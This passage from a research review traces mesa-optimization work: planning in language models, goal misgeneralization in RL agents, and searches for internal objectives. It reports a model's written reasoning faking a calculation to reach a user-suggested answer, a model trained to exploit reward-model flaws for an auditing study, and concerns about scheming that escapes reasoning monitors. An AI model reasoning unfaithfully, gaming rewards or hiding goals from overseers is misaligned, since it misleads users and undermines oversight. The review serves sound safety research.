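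The earliest such feature identified in this example is active at the word "find" near the start of the instructions, before the model has read the name of the thing to find. Activations at one position can't depend on later words, so the feature can't represent a plan for this formula at that point, though it may well influence the program. The pipeline also tries many features at several strengths, so some may pass by accident, and the split between 13 and 11 is best taken as a rough result.

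Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its *base* version, before developers trained it to follow instructions. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral numbers problem, it had features for both the right formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct program. They concluded that instruction training improves a model's plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

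Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in instruction-trained models. Hanna and Ameisen's results were mixed, with the base models slightly better at "a" and "an" and much worse at "is" and "are". They offered a reason why training on ordinary text might not teach much planning. In this training, a model always predicts the next word from the real text so far, not from its own output. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is still given "an" at the next step, so its failure to prepare doesn't make the noun harder to predict. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, which should penalize bad preparation more.

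### Where the criteria differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the models. Haiku is probably more capable than Gemma-2-2B, and there is no reason to expect both to write a couplet in the same way. But the studies also apply "planning" to different things:

| Study | What the model must represent early | What must happen to the words in between | Finding for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | A particular word | They lead up to it, as shown in examples | Haiku plans in about half of the poems |
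| Nainani and colleagues | A particular word-piece | They change when researchers suppress it | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme sound | They make the rhyme likelier than chance | All 23 models plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A word or a rhyme sound | They suit the new target better than the original words did | Qwen-3 plans forward but hardly backward |
| Ma and Rui | A rhyme, at a particular position | Nothing | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

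Suppose a model carries the sound "-it" over from the first line but chooses a word only at the end of the second. Nainani and colleagues would call this improvisation, and the speech-sound features they found in Gemma-2-2B fit that description. Hanna and Ameisen would call it forward planning. Maar and colleagues would call it successful planning if the sound also made the words in between slightly more suitable.

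The conflict over backward planning is more interesting because both groups tested Qwen-3 models on couplets. Maar and colleagues used the more sensitive test, removing the first line so that all the information about the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, either of which could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between.

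However, Maar and colleagues' edit may have changed the subject of the line as well as its sound. Lines that rhyme with "-ight" often end in "light" or "night", so the average over many of them probably includes something about brightness or darkness. Adding that average could make the model write about golden light because the subject has changed, and such a line would naturally lead to the word "light". Hanna and Ameisen edited features that respond to sounds across different words, which makes a change of subject less likely. Based on both results, small open models seem to prepare weakly for a rhyme, but nobody has yet shown how much of this effect comes from the rhyme itself rather than the subject.

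Ma and Rui's negative results don't contradict either group, since their experiment tested where the model stores information about the rhyme. A model can attend to the last word of the first line at any later point, without copying it to the line break. It could use that information to shape the whole next line or only to choose its final word, and replacing the activations can't distinguish the two.

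In every family, larger models seem to plan more. Hubinger and colleagues expected larger models to be more likely to contain mesa-optimizers, and Hobbhahn and Peigné had hoped that researchers could follow a gradual increase as models grew. The Qwen-3 results come close to such a measurement, but they cover planning rather than optimization, and the largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

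### Reasoning in writing

All of these experiments test for plans in a model's activations. Maar and colleagues call such plans *implicit*, unlike *explicit* plans, which the model writes out. A model that writes at length before it answers can also search in its text by listing options and choosing one, a point raised in the debate over loops.

The difference is partly in how many steps each kind of planning allows. Features at the line break can influence every later word, because later forward passes read them through attention. But information only moves upward through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many hidden steps the model can take in sequence, even across several passes. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme reaches the line break about halfway up the layers, so the model can only use it for later words in the remaining layers. A written word goes back in at the first layer,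 so a model that writes down its intermediate results can continue for thousands of steps.

A long search therefore has to pass through the text the model writes. This makes an elaborate search entirely within the model's activations both less plausible and less necessary. The mesa-optimizer that people imagined in 2019, with its whole search hidden inside the network, poorly describes how such a model would solve a hard problem. Written reasoning meets the requirement of search much more easily than anything researchers have found in a forward pass, and it often includes a statement of what the model is looking for.

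But the text may not show what determined the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. In the prompt, the user mentioned working the problem out by hand and getting 4. Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine. It wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, but tracing showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5.

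Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model actually did the calculation, and a wrong suggestion didn't affect the result. A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post that introduced the research, noticed that the faked calculation resembles the rhyme example because in both, the model starts from the required ending and writes something that leads there.

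The hidden part of this example was only a single division, but it settled the answer in advance and turned the visible reasoning into a justification. So even if models do long searches in text, researchers still need to know whether something in the activations has already fixed the outcome. The couplet experiments can't show how often this happens because they measured short completions. In their couplet prompts, Hanna and Ameisen even instructed Qwen-3 not to reason in writing first.

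### Planning without an objective

None of the four papers on open models cites Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper. Lindsey and colleagues discuss their planning results without mentioning mesa-optimization, and they place their work alongside the research on chess and Sokoban networks, as do Nainani and colleagues. Any influence the concept had on these experiments was therefore probably indirect.

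The papers on planning still raise the safety concern, but in different terms. Nainani and colleagues warn that hidden planning could let models pursue unintended goals. Hanna and Ameisen worry about *scheming*, in which a model works toward secret goals, and about models doing this undetected by anyone monitoring their written reasoning. For the second point they cite a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose many authors include Hubinger, Mikulik and Shah. People who had argued over the 2019 definition thus helped motivate the research, but the experiments didn't depend on the definition.

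Leaving out the objective made the experiments much easier to design. Researchers can name a planned word in advance, look for it in the activations, replace it with another word and check the output. They can repeat the test on 23 models and quantify the result. They don't have to decide whether a pattern of activations counts as a representation of value, which was hard to settle for the regression transformers and the Sokoban network.

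It also limits what we can conclude from the results. Lindsey and colleagues call the planned word a goal and write that models use such representations "to select for goal-maximizing behavior". But "rabbit" is a target, like a thermostat's temperature setting. In the terms of *Selection vs Control*, this looks like control, because the model writes toward the word and nothing in the experiments shows it ranking several possible lines by quality.

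The definitions also don't distinguish a plan that serves the user from one that doesn't. The model planned "rabbit" because somebody had asked for a rhyme, but it would also satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions if it were planning a lie. To study the model's objective as well, researchers would have to find out what inside the model favors "rabbit" over "habit". They could then try to change that preference without changing the features for either word, and see whether the model switches to "habit".

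## Whether anyone has found an internal objective that departs from the training objective

Nobody seems to have shown that a trained network searches for options that score well on an objective at odds with its training objective, which was the possibility that worried Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. Researchers have since shown many times that trained agents can behave as if they had the wrong goal, and have found representations inside networks that affect where an agent goes. Neither result demonstrates a mesa-objective as the 2019 paper defined it.

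### What it would mean for the objectives to agree

Hubinger and colleagues described the relation between the two objectives with a pair of equations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation. In the first equation, training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second, the network adopts the policy that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first equation because training evaluates only the network's behavior.

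The paper illustrates this with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximizes button presses therefore behaves exactly like one that maximizes light. The training data could in principle distinguish the two objectives, since the reward arrives only after the delay, but a process that selects networks by their behaviour doesn't use this information.

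Hubinger and colleagues expected such mismatches to be common, partly because a proxy is often simpler to represent and easier to pursue than the real objective. A cleaning robot that aims to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible does its job well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence will also clean if it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, but only until it learns otherwise.

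A forum post, *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization*, objected that the two objectives rank different things. The base objective ranks whole systems by how well they do across a task, while the mesa-objective ranks the options that one system considers in one situation. These options might be internal objects with no obvious counterpart outside the network. Functions with different inputs can't agree or disagree until someone explains how to translate between them. The post concludes that full agreement is at best an odd extreme case, and that every mesa-optimizer pursues a goal that nobody designed. The equations above obscure the problem because they treat both objectives as scoring policies, although the paper's text defines the mesa-objective as a way of choosing between outputs.

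Commenters suggested several ways to make the comparison. One pointed out that a robot that wants paperclips and a robot that wants staples have conflicting preferences even though each ranks only its own actions, because both are trying to change the same world. Another gave a recipe for the translation. If the training score is an average over situations, each output in each situation has a base score. Each internal option leads to some output, so each output can also take the mesa-score of the best option that leads to it. In the 2019 example of an agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors, this gives:

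| Maze | Where the route ends | Base score | Mesa-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Empty corner | 0 | 0 |
| New | Blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New | Red object | 0 | 1 |

The objectives agree in the training maze and conflict in the new one. Agreeing here means ranking outcomes the same way, since a mesa-objective that gave ten points for a door would lead to the same choices as one that gave a single point.

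A third commenter proposed replacing the network's internal objective with a different one and checking whether the network's score on the training objective improves. If it does, the original internal objective was not fully aligned with the training objective. The commenter acknowledged that this test assumes the internal objective can be separated from the procedure that optimizes it.

These replies answer the objection in principle, at least where the base score depends only on outputs. But they require a list of the options the network considers and the score it gives each one, which interpretability researchers have found very hard to obtain.

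### Hubinger's narrower definition

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguished alignment of a system's internal objective from alignment of the objective its behaviour suggests. The 2019 paper had defined the latter, the *behavioural objective*, as the one a perfect observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Hubinger called a system *objective robust* if the best policy for its behavioural objective fits the base objective. *Inner alignment* requires the same of the mesa-objective, so it applies only to mesa-optimizers. An inner-aligned mesa-optimizer should be objective robust, but a network that does no search can be objective robust too.

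The definitions still had gaps. They require a policy to be "impact aligned" with the base objective, but Hubinger had defined impact alignment only as an agent not doing things humans would judge bad. According to the forum post on the 2019 framework, this leaves the crucial relation between a policy and the base objective undefined. One reviewer of *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* also found it far from clear what perfect inference from behaviour would be.

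When a commenter asked whether "mesa-optimizer" still had its strict meaning, Hubinger said it still meant something that mechanistically implements search. In Hubinger's view, humans probably counted, though not as central examples, and a bag of heuristics probably didn't count unless the heuristics guided some kind of planning. Hubinger kept this strict definition but also gave experimenters a less demanding target that they could study without examining the network's internals.

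### Objectives in the in-context learning and planning experiments

The most clearly identified internal objective is in small transformers that fit a line to the examples in their prompt. That objective is squared error on the examples so far, while the training objective is error on the next element. The two objectives agree as long as the rule behind the earlier elements also produces the next one.

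An internal objective can depart from the training objective. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained networks regression examples, the networks also fitted false pairs, matching each output with the next example's input. They were still reducing the error that had been appropriate in training, although it was wrong for the new task. Hubinger and colleagues called this pattern pseudo-alignment. Here it led only to inaccurate predictions, because such a network can adjust only a temporary linear model.

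The planning studies found plans more readily than values. The value probe failed in the Sokoban network, the chess network's policy often contradicted its value output, and the rhyming experiments did not test for a value.

The Sokoban network comes closest to having an internal criterion that departs from its reward. The reward favours short routes, but the network chooses the route with the strongest path activations, which is usually but not always the shorter one. This criterion is a mild proxy in the 2019 paper's sense, since it concerns how to reach the targets rather than whether to reach them. Researchers exposed it only by editing the network.

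### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem through behaviour. They trained agents on video games in which the rewarded goal coincided with something else, then separated the two:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere | Ran to the end and usually skipped the coin |
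| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | The goal is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

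In the last game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

More varied training reduced the problem. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents went for it much more reliably. Even agents trained without this change missed the coin somewhat less often than if it had been invisible, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

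To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared the explanation that an agent is pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule with no aim. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the reward-seeking explanation. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and a probability of about 7% for a policy that got stuck when it started somewhere new. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

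They also compared the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses moves, with its critic, which estimates future reward like the critic in the Sokoban network. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor seeking the states the critic valued most highly would have stopped at the wall, but the agent walked straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", and neither had learned to get the coin.

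This result shows that a researcher looking for objectives inside a network could mistake the critic's values for the agent's goal and predict the wrong behaviour. It also gives reason to doubt that the Sokoban critic reveals that network's goal.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work on goal misgeneralization "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". They regard the two as distinct, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal optimization, and a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective.

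*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) assumes even less about internal structure. Under its definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model could do what its designers intended in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The model does not need to represent any goal, and the definition covers systems trained without reinforcement learning.

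Their most striking example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its own rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect the problem. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they don't count as pursuing a wrong goal.

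In another experiment, they trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, in games of only 25 steps. Monsters were nearly always around, so shields were useful. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step games did not do this.

They also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. Here the examples in the prompt served as training data, and they fit both a rule of asking only when necessary and a rule of always asking something first.

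Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization that involves search guided by an explicit objective, and add that "goal misgeneralization can occur without explicit search as well". The quoted claim is right, but the description doesn't match the 2019 paper, which allows for mesa-optimizers with the correct objective. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the results don't show how common it is.

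### The debt to the 2019 paper

The concept of mesa-optimization influenced these experiments more than it did those on in-context learning or planning. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger and colleagues, along with a 2019 post by Mikulik, as perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between an agent that loses its abilities in a new environment and one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. They adapted the cheese maze from a 2020 post in which Hubinger proposed experiments on inner alignment, and the keys and chests from Barnett's test environment. They also thanked Hubinger and Shah for guidance. The first version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure", which Hubinger had used in 2020.

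Machine learning researchers already knew that networks can rely on features that happen to predict the right answer in training. Langosco and colleagues cite that research, along with work from 2010 on how agents with limited experience may do better by pursuing proxies. The safety researchers distinguished goals from abilities and built tests around the difference.

Because of this history, people still use the vocabulary of mesa-optimization for results that don't involve it. The LessWrong post *levels of goals and alignment* describes an example. Its author heard someone mention a case of inner misalignment, wondered how anyone had established that a mesa-optimizer was present, and realized much later that the two of them had been talking about different things.

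### Moving the cheese inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find the goals of a misgeneralizing network, one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory.

The researchers began with about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A simple statistical model predicted its choice with 82% accuracy from three distances. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, as if the agent pursued cheese mainly when it was close by. They concluded that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one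 it pursues.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through the network were active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

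They then set one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a position they chose. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went there instead. To measure the effect, they averaged the probabilities of the steps along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes this average was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits worked poorly for squares far from the usual route to the top right.

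This resembles the test suggested by Wentworth's idea of replacing a network's goal, and the network partly passed. But the edit may have changed what the network perceived rather than its goal. A high value in a cheese channel could mean "go here", or it could mean "there is cheese here", with later layers determining how the network responds. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish the form of a goal representation from its meaning, and that distinction matters here. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese's overall effect on the activations was often equivalent to the network not seeing cheese at that location.

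The channels also track the goal that the designers intended, and the researchers found no channels for the unintended goal, the corner. They constructed a vector that made the agent more likely to head for the corner when added to the activations, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. They did not look for a search over routes or a score that the network assigns to routes. The study is good evidence that a misgeneralizing network contains editable representations that help determine where it goes, but it did not find a mesa-objective.

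Wrong rules are easier to find in models built to be readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests on what the agent sees. The researchers could tell from the tree alone that the agent hadn't learned the real task, and it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava around it. The thesis presents this as goal misgeneralization, although an agent that gets stuck would probably count as incompetent under Langosco and colleagues' definition.

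### Planted objectives and value neurons

Researchers can test more directly whether people can find a hidden objective by deliberately training one into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

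This is encouraging for auditors, but the training documents described the flaws that the model exploited, so teams could learn much about its objective by searching the data. The data might not describe an objective that arose by accident. The exercise also can't show how often training produces hidden objectives, because the researchers planted this one. And identifying a model's objective doesn't require finding a search process or a scoring rule inside it.

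Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to an internal score. They trained a probe to predict, before a language model starts its answer, whether the answer will be correct. The probe could do this using fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons, which they call *value neurons*. In a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75% to 37%. Zeroing random neurons in that layer did no harm, and zeroing the value neurons had little effect on factual questions.

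The researchers call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may simply be ones with unusually large activations. Even if it holds up, the probe found an estimate of success at the model's training task, and it couldn't have found anything else because they trained it on correct answers. A probe finds what its labels describe, so it can reveal a divergent objective only if someone has already guessed that objective. The value probes in the Sokoban network had the same limitation, since their labels came from the critic.

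Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal that they had specified in the prompt. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a text grid. Probes could recover a blurred map of the grid from the model's activations, and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were the best moves on the blurred map, so many of its mistakes may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

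Causal tests were less successful. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the edits covered all layers at once, and only at certain positions. The model may therefore not use the decoded map to choose its moves.

The most suggestive result was behavioural. When the researchers put a useless key on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67% of attempts. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This looks like a small version of the keys-and-chests failure in a language model. But the probes were trained to locate the agent, the goal and the walls, so nobody knows whether anything inside the model assigns a value to keys.

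*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic about the search for internal objectives. It reports training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then failing to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The paper argues that networks can realize the same goal in so many ways that they share no common trace of it. That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a very weak sense, and the maze and Sokoban researchers succeeded by studying activations on known inputs, not raw weights.

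### Predicting goals from training

Recent work has also made the behavioural approach more precise. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

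The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. The researchers gave each object a score and used the difference between two scores to predict how often an agent would choose one object over the other. Under this model, an agent that chooses a ring over a cross 73% of the time, and a cross over a diamond 73% of the time, should choose the ring over the diamond 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

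Brown and Young could also predict these preferences from an agent's training history, using a model with a few variables that change during training. Nobody has located those variables in the agents' activations. Still, this is probably the best measurement so far of what Hubinger and colleagues called a behavioural objective. Brown and Young studied only behaviour and found the kind of consistent ranking one would expect from an agent with an internal score.

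Researchers have also started designing training methods to prevent the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the keys and chests example and defines the suspected proxy as an explicit reward for collecting keys as well as opening chests. Levels with three keys and ten chests mostly don't distinguish this proxy from the true goal, because an agent needs nearly every key to open chests, but levels with ten keys and three chests mostly do. Critics of the 2019 framework had asked for this kind of comparison between two explicit rewards, but here the researchers supplied both rewards themselves.

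### A loosened question or a missing quantity

On one reading of this history, the concept was useful because it led researchers to a better question, even though they left part of it behind. The 2019 paper raised the question of what a trained model would aim for and why that might differ from what its designers had rewarded. Within two years, people who had discussed the paper had designed experiments to study this. They dropped the requirement of internal search because, as Barnett and Shah had argued, an agent can do harm without it, and because nobody could yet test for it.

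The less favourable reading is that they left behind the distinctive part of the concept. Langosco and colleagues could measure how often an agent misses a coin, and Mini and colleagues could measure how often an edit changes an agent's route, but nobody has measured a mesa-objective that conflicts with the training objective. In November 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists* still illustrated such a conflict with evolution and human desires, as the 2019 paper had, rather than with a network. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, also rejects the framing. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argues that it is a mistake to try to capture what people want in a loss function and then make an AI care only about that.

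The historical evidence better supports the favourable reading, because the experimenters say where their ideas came from. But that reading credits the concept with prompting a question about behaviour, and under the 2019 definition behaviour can't settle whether a system is an optimizer. The critics are right so far that no one has found an internal objective that departs from the training objective, though researchers have hardly studied the most promising case, a network that both searches and pursues the wrong targets. The networks used to study misgeneralization may not search, and the Sokoban network in which researchers studied search pursues the right targets.

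An obvious next experiment would combine the two by training a Sokoban network on levels where every target is against the right-hand wall, then testing it on levels where the targets are elsewhere. If the network still pushed boxes to the wall, researchers could check whether it plans paths backward from empty squares along the wall, and whether erasing the activity at those squares makes it push the boxes to the targets instead.
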